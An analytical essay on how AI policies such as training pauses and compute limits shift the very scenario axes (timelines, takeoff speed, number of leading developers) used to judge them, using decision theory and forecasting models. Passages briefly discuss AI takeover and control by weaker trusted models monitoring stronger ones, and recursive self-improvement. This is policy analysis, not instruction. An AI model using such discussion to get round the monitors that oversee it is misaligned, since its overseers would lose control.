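# When AI policies change the scenarios used to judge them: timelines, takeoff speed and the number of leading developers

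## What is a scenario grid, and when does a policy move its axes?

People who compare policies for advanced AI do not know when AI will match human workers, who will be ahead at that point, or how fast AI will improve afterward. To deal with this uncertainty, they often use a scenario grid, which is a table that crosses two or more uncertain features of the future. Each feature is an axis, and each combination is a cell. The analyst judges how well each policy would do in each cell. A reader who thinks that AI will come soon and be hard to control can look up the matching cell and find the policy the analyst prefers there.

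Suppose one of the policies is a pause, in which governments agree to halt the training of the most capable AI systems. The analyst scores it under "short timelines", meaning, say, that AI able to replace human workers arrives within five years. But the pause is meant to prevent exactly that. A pause that works would move the world out of the "short timelines" column, so the score in that column can only describe a pause that failed or was too brief to matter.

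In economics terms, an axis is exogenous if the policy being tested does not affect it, and endogenous if the policy does. The same axis can be either, depending on the policy. For example, timelines are approximately exogenous for a scheme to train more AI inspectors, but endogenous for a pause.

AI companies are now debating measures of this kind in public. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) for pacing, which means deliberately slowing the advance of the most capable AI by rule or agreement. He hopes this will give developers "an extra year or two" to make AI safer before models reach critical levels of capability. On 30 November 2026 he went further and announced that Anthropic had put off the main training run of its next model until at least January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training,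 urges AI guardrails*). He still rejects an outright pause as infeasible and undesirable. In the essay that accompanied the announcement, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he also objected to thinking of AI as a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster, and so in effect to treating the odds as exogenous, because the people who build and govern AI can change them.

### The features that analysts put on the axes

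Timelines are the time until AI reaches a stated level of capability, and analysts use different levels. *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* (SammyDMartin, Bullock and Katzke, 2024) uses the point at which AI can fully substitute for a human remote worker at any economically or scientifically relevant task. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), by the research group Forethought, uses the full automation of AI research and development and considers three dates for it, the end of 2027, of 2035 and of 2045.

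The date when AI research leaves human hands matters to policy because some measures take years to have an effect. Forethought points out that outreach to students, or support for politicians at the start of their careers, is worth much more if that date is 2035 or 2045. Detailed plans that use existing safety techniques are worth most if it is 2027 or earlier.

Takeoff speed is how quickly AI moves from one stated high level of capability to a much higher one. The main reason to expect a fast takeoff is that AI may come to do AI research. The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, which Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines as a system designing and developing its own successor with full autonomy. In *takeoff speeds presentation at anthropic*, a summary of a talk, the speaker guesses that software advances drove about half of AI progress over the preceding five years, and suggests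 that their pace might increase, for example, tenfold once AI can fully automate AI research. The speaker discusses several obstacles that could prevent this but finds none decisive: good ideas may become harder to find, developers may have to retrain each model from scratch, and experiments need a lot of computing.

A slow takeoff gives institutions more warning and more time to use AI systems they can still control. Forethought argues that the most viable ways of preventing an AI takeover (AI systems seizing power from people) rely on weaker, trusted models to watch and constrain stronger ones, which works less well if capabilities rise quickly.

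Polarity is whether one actor leads in advanced AI (a unipolar world) or several are close together (a multipolar one). It determines whom a policy has to bind. If one company or country is far ahead, its own restraint may be enough, whereas close rivals need an agreement they can check. Polarity also shifts with the date. In Forethought's 2027 scenario, the leader is very likely one of today's American front-runners. By 2035 China has a substantial possibility of leading, and by 2045 China and the US are about equally likely to lead.

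Alignment difficulty is how hard it is to make powerful AI systems reliably do what their developers intend. SammyDMartin and colleagues rate it on a scale from 1 to 10. At levels 1 to 3, current techniques, such as training a model on people's ratings of its answers, are enough. At levels 4 to 7, developers also need methods that are still experimental, such as inspecting a model's internal workings. At levels 8 to 10, alignment either needs fundamentally new approaches or is impossible. The harder alignment is, the less it helps to have a careful developer in the lead, because that developer cannot control the system it builds either.

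Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run AI. It is less often an axis than the thing a policy acts on, since governments can count chips and restrict their sale. Better algorithms get more out of the same chips, so effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. A limit on chips alone therefore leaves algorithmic efficiency free to grow. Some plans for slowing AI don't act on compute. Amodei would rather block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

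### Building and reading a grid

SammyDMartin and colleagues give an unusually explicit example. They compare three broad strategies for transformative AI, their term for systems at the remote-worker level:

- Cooperative Development uses national and international regulation to keep trustworthy developers ahead, and has many actors build and spread defensive AI.
- Strategic Advantage has the United States, alone or with allies, take effective control of its AI laboratories and race to a dominant position.
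- Global Moratorium slows or halts development above some level of capability everywhere, through means such as ceilings on training compute and controls on the sale of chips.

Their two axes are timelines and alignment difficulty. They present the result as a heat map, a grid in which colour shows which strategy they prefer. Put into words and simplified to nine cells, their preferences come out roughly like this:

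| Alignment difficulty | Short timelines (under 5 years) | Medium timelines (5 to 20 years) | Long timelines (over 20 years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (1–3) | Strategic Advantage; Global Moratorium gains ground if AI is due by about 2027 | Cooperative Development | Cooperative Development |
| Moderate (4–7) | Strategic Advantage or Global Moratorium | Cooperative Development with stronger oversight; Strategic Advantage still matters at levels 5–6 | Cooperative Development |
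| Very hard (8–10) | Global Moratorium | Global Moratorium | Cooperative Development |

Cooperation needs time, so it is the best strategy throughout the right-hand column. It drops out when timelines are very short because the incentive to race or defect is too strong. Racing makes some sense if the winner can control what it builds. If nobody can, it doesn't matter who wins, and stopping is the only one of the three strategies that helps.

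The heat map depends on several stated assumptions. The paper treats all three strategies as feasible in principle, though it considers Cooperative Development the easiest to bring about and a moratorium the hardest. To isolate the effect of the two axes, it asks readers to start with no preference among the three, which it calls unrealistic. It also assumes that good-faith dealings with China are possible, that regulators can make companies test for alignment, and that bad actors will not always overtake the large government-backed projects.

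The paper also assumes that governments could coordinate effectively to slow AI down, especially after strong evidence of danger. This fits awkwardly with the grid's design, because the horizontal axis is the date AI arrives, and that date would then depend partly on what governments choose.

The paper acknowledges that each strategy it discusses affects timelines. It defines Strategic Advantage as including the acceleration of AI, and warns that adopting this strategy too early would speed up both the technology and the rivalry without delivering the advantage any sooner. Cooperative Development would support a large build-out of computing only if the gain to defensive technology justified the time lost. A moratorium could create an overhang (room for a rapid gain in capability if the restriction ended), since chips might keep improving while research on the most advanced AI stopped.

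The scores reflect some of this. Strategic Advantage does worse under long timelines partly because there is more time to lose by accelerating. The paper therefore counts acceleration against a strategy within a cell, but it does not move the world to another cell. The bottom row of the table shows the difference. *A Narrow Path*, which the paper cites, calls for a 20-year moratorium. If AI would otherwise arrive in four years and the moratorium holds, AI arrives after more than 20 years, which puts the world in the column where the same table recommends Cooperative Development. The paper mentions that some moratorium plans end in such a switch, but the heat map does not represent it.

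This grid has no separate axis for takeoff speed, which is treated as correlated with timelines, so that a later arrival generally goes with a slower takeoff. Forethought expects the same, for two reasons. First, improvements in software feed back into AI progress faster than improvements in chip production do, and AI will probably automate the faster loops earlier. Second, if each gain in intelligence is hard to achieve, AI will both arrive late and take off slowly. Both reasons rely on a late arrival being evidence of how AI progress works, which it is not if AI arrives late because a law held it back.

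An earlier grid did put takeoff speed on an axis, against three levels of alignment difficulty: systems are aligned by default, developers can align them with effort, or safety requires a mathematical proof. Its author concluded that the faster the takeoff and the harder the alignment problem, the more of the useful governance work has to happen before takeoff. He also looked for measures that would help anywhere on the grid. One was much better computer security at AI laboratories, partly because it could prevent or slow some kinds of takeoff. That policy could therefore change takeoff speed, which is one of the grid's own axes.

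### How far policy can move each axis

Alignment difficulty in principle is the axis that policy can hardly change. If current techniques fail in systems much more capable than people, no law will make them work. But the difficulty also depends on what kind of AI developers build, and Forethought suggests that the current kind may be unusually safe, because training on human text gives models a deep understanding of human values. A delay long enough for a different approach to take over could make alignment harder or easier. For a delay of a year or two, it seems reasonable to hold this axis fixed.

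Timelines, takeoff speed and polarity are separate axes, and the events of November 2026 included a proposal aimed at each. Anthropic's postponement of a training run bears on timelines. It lasts at least six weeks and binds only one company, so if competitors carry on, it may barely change when the industry as a whole reaches a given level of capability.

Anthropic aims another measure at takeoff speed. After training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it in research to improve the capabilities of later models. Diario TI reports that Amodei describes such steps as the start of a framework he wants legislators to adopt, and that his proposed law would set the initial wait at 60 to 90 days, with an exception for safety work. A rule like this targets the loop in which each model helps build the next, so it could lengthen the time between human-level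 AI and AI far beyond that level, even if it barely changed when human-level AI first appears.

Polarity, the number of leading developers, changes when some developers hold back more than others. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models in September 2026 and has said that this put it at a competitive disadvantage. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, the company now wants common standards so that firms that take longer over safety do not lose ground to faster rivals. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* describes an earlier proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that developers agree on limits and not cross them until they can better understand and monitor AI. A shared limit would tend to keep the leading companies close together below it, whereas a pause by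 one company lets the others catch up or pull ahead. Pachocki did not name an initial limit or a date, so we can only guess how much effect his proposal would have.

Grids often leave out how much of the alignment problem researchers have solved by the time dangerous systems arrive, or combine it with alignment difficulty. Policy affects this progress only through research effort. A government can pay for more researchers, and a delay can give them longer to work. The benefit of that extra time varies. Amodei thinks that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about the risks of powerful models from the weak ones they had, and that today's models are an "almost endless gold mine" by comparison. If he is right, a year's delay would allow far more alignment research now than it would have then. It would still help little if researchers had no access to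 capable models, or if their employers kept them on other work.

How far an axis moves also depends on who is acting. Forethought wrote its note largely for researchers and funders deciding where to put their effort, and it takes the three arrival dates as given, which is mostly sensible for that audience. A grant that pays for two people to study the inner workings of models will not measurably change the year in which AI research becomes fully automated, so the funder can treat timelines as fixed. A government that can close data centres or block chip exports cannot do the same, and nor can a frontier company deciding whether to start its next training run, because their decisions could change the timelines.

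A funder who scores a small grant with timelines held fixed can leave out the effect the grant was meant to have, even if the grant barely changes timelines on average. Suppose that a donation to a campaign raises the chance of a two-year pause by a tenth of a percentage point. On average, it delays advanced AI by less than a day. But the donation only has an effect in the worlds where it causes the pause, and in those worlds timelines are two years longer.

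## How does a grid mislead when a policy moves the world between cells?

To get a recommendation out of a grid, an analyst usually multiplies how well a policy does in each cell by how likely that cell is, then adds up the results:

> fixed-weight score = Σ P(cell) × value(policy, cell)

Σ means the sum over all cells. Forethought recommends this kind of reasoning when it tells people to consider both how likely AI is to arrive on each date and how much difference they could make if it did. This works for a small funder, whose grants barely change the arrival date.

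P(cell) is the same number whatever the policy. An analyst who compares a pause with no pause therefore gives both the same chance of, say, a fast takeoff, even if the pause would change that chance. The corrected score gives each policy its own probabilities:

> corrected score = Σ P(cell given the policy) × value(policy, cell)

The two scores agree if the policy leaves the probabilities where they were. If it doesn't, the policy's total effect (its corrected score minus the score of doing nothing) has two parts:

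> gain within cells = Σ P(cell given no policy) × [value(policy, cell) − value(no policy, cell)]
>
> gain or loss from moving = Σ [P(cell given the policy) − P(cell given no policy)] × value(policy, cell)

The first part of a policy's effect is how much it improves each cell, weighted by how likely the cell was at the start. The second is how much probability the policy shifts into or out of each cell, multiplied by what that cell is worth. The fixed-weight score leaves out the second part.

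### A policy that helps in every cell and still does harm

In this invented example, governments are considering a pause, the only uncertainty is takeoff speed, and value means the chance of a good outcome. The pause would give safety researchers extra years, which would raise that chance by ten percentage points whether takeoff is slow or fast.

| | Slow takeoff | Fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| No pause | 0.70 | 0.30 |
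| Pause | 0.80 | 0.40 |

Without the pause, the chance of a fast takeoff is 0.3, so doing nothing scores 0.7 × 0.70 + 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.58. If the pause leaves that chance unchanged, it scores 0.7 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.40 = 0.68 and looks clearly worthwhile.

But suppose that developers stockpile chips during the pause and use them all when it ends, which raises the chance of a fast takeoff to 0.6. The pause now scores 0.4 × 0.80 + 0.6 × 0.40 = 0.56, which is worse than doing nothing. The gain within cells is still 0.10, but the loss from moving between cells is 0.12, because the pause moves 0.3 of probability from a cell worth 0.80 to one worth 0.40.

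The pause breaks even if it raises the chance of a fast takeoff to 0.55, where it scores 0.58, the same as doing nothing. With the pause in place, a slow takeoff is worth 0.40 more than a fast one, so each percentage point of probability that moves from slow to fast lowers the pause's score by 0.004. The 0.10 gained within cells can therefore offset a shift of up to 25 percentage points. In this example that limit is the same for any starting probability, so an analyst can use it without knowing how likely a fast takeoff was initially.

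The split into two parts depends on which probabilities the analyst uses as weights. Suppose instead that the pause helps only under fast takeoff, raising the chance of a good outcome there from 0.30 to 0.50, and that the chance of a fast takeoff again rises from 0.3 to 0.6. The total effect is zero. If the analyst weights the improvement by the old probabilities, as in the formulas above, the total splits into a gain of 0.06 within cells and a loss of 0.06 from moving between them. With the new probabilities, the gain and the loss are each 0.12. Both methods are valid, but analysts should agree on one before they compare results.

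The reversal is related to Simpson's paradox, which Pearl describes as an event making an outcome more likely in a population but less likely in every subgroup. The signs can also be swapped. For example, a drug can appear to help both men and women but seem to harm patients overall, because the people who took it were mostly of the sex that recovers less often. Taking the drug does not change a patient's sex, so the subgroup figures are the ones to trust. The pause should be judged by the overall figure because it changes how fast takeoff is. A theorem on a lecture slide, *The Sure Thing Principle*, gives the condition that separates the two cases. An action that makes an event more likely in every subgroup must make it more likely overall, provided that the action does not change the distribution of the subgroups.

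### Why "best in every cell" fails as a test

One option dominates another if it does better in every possible state of the world. Dominance is attractive because it seems to make forecasting unnecessary. If a pause beats no pause under both slow and fast takeoff, there seems to be no need to argue about which is coming.

Leonard Savage defended a principle of this kind, the sure-thing principle, in his 1954 book *The Foundations of Statistics*. He gave the example of a businessman who would buy a property if the Republicans won the next election and would also buy it if the Democrats won. The businessman can buy without waiting for the result. This reasoning is sound because his purchase will not change who wins.

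Savage's theory has that kind of independence built in. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains, his states are features of the world that the decision-maker has no control over. The value of an act *f* is then

> U(f) = Σ u(f(s)) × P(s)

where *s* is a state, *f(s)* is the outcome of the act in that state, *u* is how good the outcome is, and *P(s)* is the probability of the state. This is the fixed-weight score with states in place of cells. One set of probabilities will do for every act because no act changes them. An analyst who puts takeoff speed on an axis and then tests a pause is using Savage's formula on something that is not a state in Savage's sense.

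The philosopher James Joyce, in *Decision Theory* (2005), describes the standard decision table in one line: "The agent decides the row, the world decides the column". He lists four conditions for a well-formed problem, and one is that the agent does not believe she can causally influence which state obtains. He shows what happens otherwise with a man who likes to drink at parties but has to drive home:

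| | Car accident | No accident |
|---|---|---|
| Drink | −100 | 1 |
| Stay sober | −101 | 0 |

Drinking is better by one point in both columns, so it dominates, but it is obviously bad advice because drinking makes an accident more likely. An accident is 101 points worse than no accident, so drinking becomes the worse choice once it raises the chance of an accident by more than 1/101, or just under one percentage point. The 25-point limit on the pause is calculated the same way, by dividing the gain within cells by the gap between them. In the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a student uses a similar table to conclude that she should not study for her exam.

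There are two ways out. One is to change the formula. Richard Jeffrey, whose theory dates from 1965, let the probabilities depend on the act:

> Des(p) = Σ Des(pᵢ) × P(pᵢ given p)

Here *p* is the act, the *pᵢ* are the ways things could turn out if it happens, and *Des* is how desirable each is. The corrected score has this form. Jeffrey's theory does not include the sure-thing principle, so it gives no reason to prefer a policy just because it does better in every cell. It has a weaker rule, that no option can be strictly better or strictly worse than all the ways it could turn out. The pause satisfies this rule, since 0.56 lies between 0.40 and 0.80.

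In a grid, P(cell given the policy) should mean how likely the cell would be if governments adopted the policy. The analyst should not estimate it simply by looking at the kinds of world in which governments tend to adopt the policy. For example, governments will probably be readier to agree to a pause after an alarming jump in AI capability. If so, fast takeoffs will be common in worlds with a pause, even if the pauses did nothing to cause them, and an ordinary conditional probability would count this against the pause. On the causal view, a good decision aims at good outcomes, not evidence of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* illustrates the difference between causing an outcome and being evidence of it with a coin of unknown bias. Getting heads is evidence that the next toss will also be heads, but has no effect on it.

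The other solution is to keep Savage's formula and change the columns. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a smoker deciding whether to quit. Savage would need columns for how the smoker's body is disposed to react to smoking, because the decision doesn't change that. Lifespan is a more natural choice, but smoking affects it. David Lewis, who developed one version of causal decision theory, used states that describe whether and how the things a person cares about depend on what the person does.

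There are four such states for the pause. The table lists them with probabilities that fit the example, assuming the pause never prevents a fast takeoff.

| How takeoff depends on the pause | Probability | Value with pause | Value without pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow either way | 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Fast either way | 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Fast only with the pause | 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Fast only without the pause | 0 | 0.80 | 0.30 |

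The probabilities are now the same for both options, and weighting the outcomes by them gives the correct scores of 0.56 and 0.58. The pause is no longer better in every row, because it does much worse in the third. It appeared to dominate in the original grid because that grid in effect had only the first two rows, where the pause makes no difference to takeoff speed.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, however, that in many real decisions it is hard to find states that are independent of the acts, and that choosing them requires prior beliefs about what depends on what. Someone who fills in the third row is already judging whether pauses cause fast takeoffs. Changing the columns makes that judgement explicit, but it still has to come from evidence about AI.

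### No credit for leaving a bad cell

The fixed-weight score has so far made a policy look better than it is, but it can just as easily make a good policy look bad. This matters most for policies whose whole purpose is to move the world to a different cell.

Another invented policy limits how quickly developers can use new models in their own research. It pushes some research into secrecy, which lowers the chance of a good outcome by 0.02 in each case, to 0.68 under a slow takeoff and 0.28 under a fast one. But it also cuts the chance of a fast takeoff from 0.3 to 0.1.

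This rule fails a dominance test because it is worse than doing nothing in every cell. Its fixed-weight score is also lower, at 0.56 against 0.58. But its corrected score is 0.9 × 0.68 + 0.1 × 0.28 = 0.64, six points better than doing nothing. The rule loses two points within cells and gains eight by moving probability out of the bad cell. All of its benefit falls in the last row of the table above, "fast only without the pause" (reading "this rule" for "the pause"), which the ordinary grid leaves out.

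Much of this confusion comes from the labels on the cells, which can have two meanings. "Short timelines" can mean that AI would arrive within five years if nobody intervened, or that it does arrive within five years with the policy in place. Suppose AI is on course to arrive in four years and governments impose a pause that adds five. Under the first meaning, this case belongs in the "short timelines" column, and the analyst counts the five extra years of preparation as an effect of the pause. Under the second, the column includes only cases where the pause failed to delay AI past five years.

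Either meaning works if the analyst uses it throughout. Under the first, the fixed-weight score is correct, because the policy cannot change what would have happened without it. Forecasts of AI timelines are usually closer to the first meaning, since most forecasters do not have a particular new policy in mind. But people naturally judge how a policy would do in a cell by imagining life in that cell, which is the second meaning. An analyst who multiplies these forecasts by these judgments mixes the two meanings, and the resulting score is wrong under both.

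Even the first meaning needs a forecast that assumes the policy is absent, and a published forecast may not make that assumption. In the pause example, the chance of a fast takeoff is 0.6 with the pause and 0.3 without it. A forecaster who thinks there is a one-in-five chance of a pause will report an overall chance of 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.36. That is a sensible overall forecast, but it is higher than the 0.3 chance without a pause and far lower than the 0.6 chance with one.

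### Long timelines with and without a pause

An analyst who tries to fix these problems by moving the policy to another column will probably give it too much credit for changing the world. The pause turns short timelines into long ones, so the analyst would use its value under "long timelines", but that column describes worlds in which AI came late on its own.

Late arrival of AI is a sign of slow takeoff when it happens naturally but not when a policy causes the delay, and the difference can be large. Suppose that progress is equally likely to be easy or hard. If it is easy, AI arrives in five years and has a 60% chance of a fast takeoff. If it is hard, AI arrives in 15 years and has a 10% chance. Without restrictions, an arrival in year 15 shows that progress was hard, so the estimated chance of a fast takeoff should be 10%.

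Now suppose that a treaty holds AI back until year 15 in both cases, so the late date no longer shows which case is true. Even if the treaty has no effect on takeoff, the chance of a fast takeoff is now 35%, the average of the two cases. If the treaty creates an overhang that raises the chance in the easy case from 60% to 80%, the average is 45%. The analyst who borrowed the figure from the long-timelines column would still be using 10%.

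In this way, a pause may both lengthen timelines and speed up takeoff. A two-axis grid can include a cell for long timelines with fast takeoff, but analysts may give it little attention because that combination seldom occurs without intervention. The heat map of strategies described earlier has no such cell because it is based on the assumption that slow takeoff generally comes with long timelines.

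The same difficulty affects estimates of the value of later dates. Forethought estimates that, if the world avoids an AI takeover, the future is worth 30 to 50% more if AI research is fully automated in 2035 than if it is fully automated in 2027. This estimate compares two kinds of world that differ in much besides the date, so it doesn't measure the benefit of an eight-year pause. In one of the two sets of guesses behind it, the risk of a coup in a dominant United States is about 22% if the date is 2027 and 10% if it is 2035, for reasons that include slower takeoff and a better-prepared world. A pause might give the world time to prepare without slowing takeoff, and then only part of that drop in risk would follow. Forethought treats the figures as very rough and says that making the estimates on a different day could have changed which date came out ahead.

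So each advantage or disadvantage of late arrival has to be checked separately. The left-hand column below lists some things that Forethought associates with later arrival. The right-hand column gives judgements about a pause, which Forethought's note does not discuss.

| What tends to come with a later date | Would a pause bring it too? |
|---|---|
| Eight to 18 more years of progress in science, philosophy and mathematics | Yes, in proportion to the length of the pause |
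| Businesses and governments get used to AI at roughly today's level | Yes, if the pause stops the training of new models but leaves existing ones in use |
| More money and people for AI safety | Perhaps, if funders stay interested once the danger seems further off |
| China becomes more likely to lead | It depends on whether the pause binds China, and on whether its chip industry keeps advancing |
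| Takeoff is slower because each improvement is hard to achieve | No, because a pause does not make the improvements harder |

A late arrival caused by policy can also be better than a natural one. Governments that have kept a pause going for ten years must have found some way to check what AI developers are doing, and they may be able to use it again when development resumes. If AI were merely difficult to build, the world might reach the same year with no agreements or inspectors. It would therefore be a mistake to deal with the problem by subtracting a fixed amount from the value of every pause. The analyst needs to say what kind of pause it is and what happens during it.

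### When a grid is only a test of robustness

A defender of grids can reply that many analysts never put probabilities on the cells. They use a grid to check whether a policy would work in a wide range of circumstances, and they make no forecast that the policy could invalidate.

Decision theory has a respectable version of this idea. Joyce describes how some theorists handle beliefs that are too vague for a single set of probabilities. They use a collection of such sets, and an option is unambiguously worth choosing only if it comes out best under every one. The pause in the first example seems to pass this test, because it adds ten points whatever the chance of a fast takeoff.

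But the analyst has varied the chance of a fast takeoff while keeping it equal with and without the pause. Being unsure of that chance doesn't justify assuming that the pause won't change it. If the two chances can differ, the pause is better only when it raises the chance of a fast takeoff by less than 25 percentage points. Someone who claims that the pause is robust doesn't have to forecast takeoff speed, but does have to argue that the increase would be smaller than that.

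The defence does hold in some cases. "Best in every cell" is a good test if the policy barely affects the axes, as with a scheme to train more inspectors, or cannot affect them, as with whether today's alignment techniques would work on far more capable systems. The defence also holds if the policy helps in every cell and can only move the world towards better ones, since the movement then adds to the gain. The fixed-weight score is then too low, but it still favours the right policy.

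A stricter test doesn't require knowing how the policy moves the world between cells. If the policy's lowest score in any cell is higher than the highest score without it, no shift between cells can make the policy harmful. Few real policies would pass this test, and the pause fails by a wide margin because it scores 0.40 under fast takeoff, while doing nothing scores 0.70 under slow takeoff.

Some analysts care mainly about the worst case. Joyce mentions the maximin rule, which picks the option whose worst outcome is at least as good as the worst outcome of any alternative. Maximin favors the pause, with 0.40 against 0.30, and still does so even if the pause makes the worst case twice as likely. This is a consistent position, but it gives no weight to how likely the worst case is. It also depends on which cells remain possible under each policy. If a policy ruled out fast takeoff, its worst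 case would be a slow one, and a grid that still scored it under fast takeoff would count an impossible outcome against it.

If nobody knows which way a policy would shift the probabilities, holding them fixed may be reasonable, because in these examples the score depends only on the average shift. If the pause is as likely to lower the chance of a fast takeoff by 30 points as to raise it by 30, the average is still 0.3 and the score is still 0.68. But this requires a reason to think that the two possibilities balance. If the pause is equally likely to raise the chance by 30 points or leave it unchanged, the average is 0.45 and the score is 0.62. The pause would still be better than doing nothing, but by four points instead of ten.

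## How far do compute limits delay advanced AI?

To estimate how much a policy delays AI, an analyst needs a forecast that leaves the policy out, but some published forecasts include it. Many forecasters never state their baseline policy, meaning the policies they take for granted.

### What a forecast already assumes

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, clarified in a 2026 update that its forecasts now describe what happens if development goes "as fast as is technically feasible", with no government stepping in to slow it. Its earlier forecasts were ambiguous. The supplementary materials implied an allowance for slowdowns, but the group had not thought much about the question, and some members assumed the opposite.

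Metaculus, a website that collects predictions, instead scores forecasters on what actually happens, so someone who expects a treaty to slow AI should give a later date. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which describes the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, cites a combined estimate from Metaculus and the prediction market Manifold that artificial general intelligence has an even chance of arriving by 2030. Even if the project used the same definition of that milestone, its date and the Metaculus date would still be forecasts of different things.

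An analyst who puts the Metaculus kind of forecast on a grid can count a pause twice. Suppose that AI arrives in five years without a pause and in nine years with one, and that forecasters think a pause is as likely as not. They would put half the probability on year five and half on year nine, for an average of seven years. If the analyst treats this as the forecast without a pause and adds four years throughout to model one, the half at year five correctly moves to year nine, but the half at year nine, which already includes a pause, moves to year 13. The average becomes 11 years instead of nine.

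The row for doing nothing is also wrong, because half of its probability is at year nine, a date that only a pause could produce. On average, the error is the length of the delay multiplied by the probability that forecasters gave the pause. It is therefore small for a policy that nobody expects and large for one that politicians and AI companies are already debating.

The AI Futures baseline avoids double counting, but it assumes development at full technical speed. OpenAI has already halted training and Anthropic has put off a training run, so development would be slower than that even without a new limit. A government considering a new limit would learn more by comparing it with present policies left in place.

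### Forecasts that depend on whether governments pause

Governments are more likely to pause AI development after an alarming jump in capability. If forecasters are asked when advanced AI will arrive with a pause and when it will arrive without one, the difference between their answers will therefore reflect that jump as well as the effect of the pause.

Suppose that without a pause AI would arrive in either three or 13 years, with equal probability, and that a pause adds three years in both cases. If AI is three years away, the warning signs are plain and governments adopt a pause 40% of the time, compared with 10% if it is 13 years away.

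| | AI was close | AI was distant | Average arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments pause | 80% (arrives in year 6) | 20% (year 16) | 8 years |
| Governments don't pause | 40% (year 3) | 60% (year 13) | 9 years |

The pause delays AI by three years in every case, so the average would be 11 years if governments always paused and eight if they never did. But a forecaster who answers both questions perfectly will say eight years with a pause and nine without, as if pausing brought AI forward. The same questions would instead overstate the delay if governments mostly agreed to pause when progress had stalled and they had little to lose.

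Forecasters can reduce the problem by holding constant what people know when they decide. For example, they might assume that a particular model has just come out, then estimate when advanced AI would arrive if governments acted at that point and if they did not. They can also model AI progress and change only the compute input. The AI Futures Project rebuilt part of its model while working on Plan A, its proposal for an agreement, and can now estimate the effect of policies that cut the compute available for AI development.

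### A model in which research depends on compute

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses this second method to examine what happens to AI agents' time horizon if compute growth slows. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, defines the time horizon as the length of software task that an agent completes successfully half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. This horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, while the compute that developers used also grew exponentially.

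The model has two equations:

> Y = F(A × C)
>
> dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

In the first equation, *Y* is the time horizon, *C* is training compute and *A* is the efficiency of the algorithms, so the horizon depends on effective compute. The second equation describes how algorithms improve. *E* is experimental compute, which researchers use to test ideas. The exponent *λ* sets how much it helps to run more experiments, and *β* sets how quickly new ideas get harder to find as algorithms improve. The second equation has no term for researchers, whether human or AI.

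If experimental compute grows steadily, the second equation soon settles into a state where algorithms improve at *λ/β* times the growth rate of experimental compute (all growth rates here are logarithmic). Both parts of effective compute then depend on compute growth. If developers also keep dividing their compute between experiments and training in the same proportion, this gives:

> growth of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

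Here *γ* is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when training compute rises by 1% and the algorithms stay the same. The horizon and compute have both grown at constant rates, so in the model *γ* must have been constant too. If it stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon. Adding human researchers to the second equation changes this only slightly. With figures for OpenAI, whose staff has grown about 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth lowers horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

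Whitfill and colleagues used two families of models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, to test whether *γ* is constant. The models in each family differ in size but use nearly the same algorithms, so differences in their performance are mostly due to compute. If *γ* is constant, plotting the horizon against compute on logarithmic axes should give a straight line with the same slope for both families.

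After the team allowed each combination of model family and benchmark its own starting level, a single slope explained about 91% of the remaining variation in 30 data points. Correcting for how efficiently the developers had divided compute between model size and training data raised this to 95%. The team estimates *γ* at about 0.45, so doubling training compute lengthens the horizon by about 37%.

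The paper does not treat this as decisive, since it covers only two model families and the line flattens somewhat for the largest models. The team also inferred most of the horizons from scores on other benchmarks. More importantly for policy, the test concerns only the first equation. It shows that more training compute gives a longer horizon, but it gives no evidence that algorithms improve more slowly when researchers have fewer chips for experiments. That assumption is why a compute slowdown delays advanced AI so much in this model.

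The forecast uses OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth continues at about its past rate until 2028 and then slows. AI agents would succeed at one-month tasks half the time by 2029 on the old trend, but not until 2033 with the slowdown. If they have to succeed 80% of the time, the delay is seven years. Longer tasks and higher reliability bring longer delays because more of the progress towards them happens after growth has slowed. When the team let *γ* decline with size, as the flattening suggests it might, the delay in reaching a one-week horizon rose from two years to seven.

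The paper describes this scenario as mainly illustrative, and the four-year delay is sensitive to how fast AI was already improving. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* cites a more recent doubling time of about four months. At that pace, agents might pass the one-month mark around or before the start of the slowdown, and the delay to that particular milestone would mostly disappear.

The delay in the paper comes from a slowdown based on a company's spending plans, not from a policy, and other forecasters already expect a similar slowdown. The AI Futures model, for instance, allows for slower growth in compute as developers reach the limits of chip production, investment and energy. If a government restricted compute growth to what developers could have managed anyway, the restriction would cause no delay.

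### Could software alone drive a takeoff?

Whitfill and colleagues leave researchers out of the second equation, which rules out by assumption a takeoff in which AI keeps improving its own software without more chips. They say their model is accurate only if compute is the bottleneck, or until such a takeoff begins.

The case for a software-driven takeoff rests on the loop described earlier, in which AI helps to build better AI. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when this loop would keep accelerating with compute and human labour held constant:

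> effect of past algorithms on new discoveries + (effect of AI capability on discoveries × effect of algorithms on AI capability) > 1

Each effect is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing that results from a 1% change in another. The first term has been well below one in industries from farming to semiconductors, because each improvement makes the next harder to find, so the AI loop in brackets has to make up the difference.

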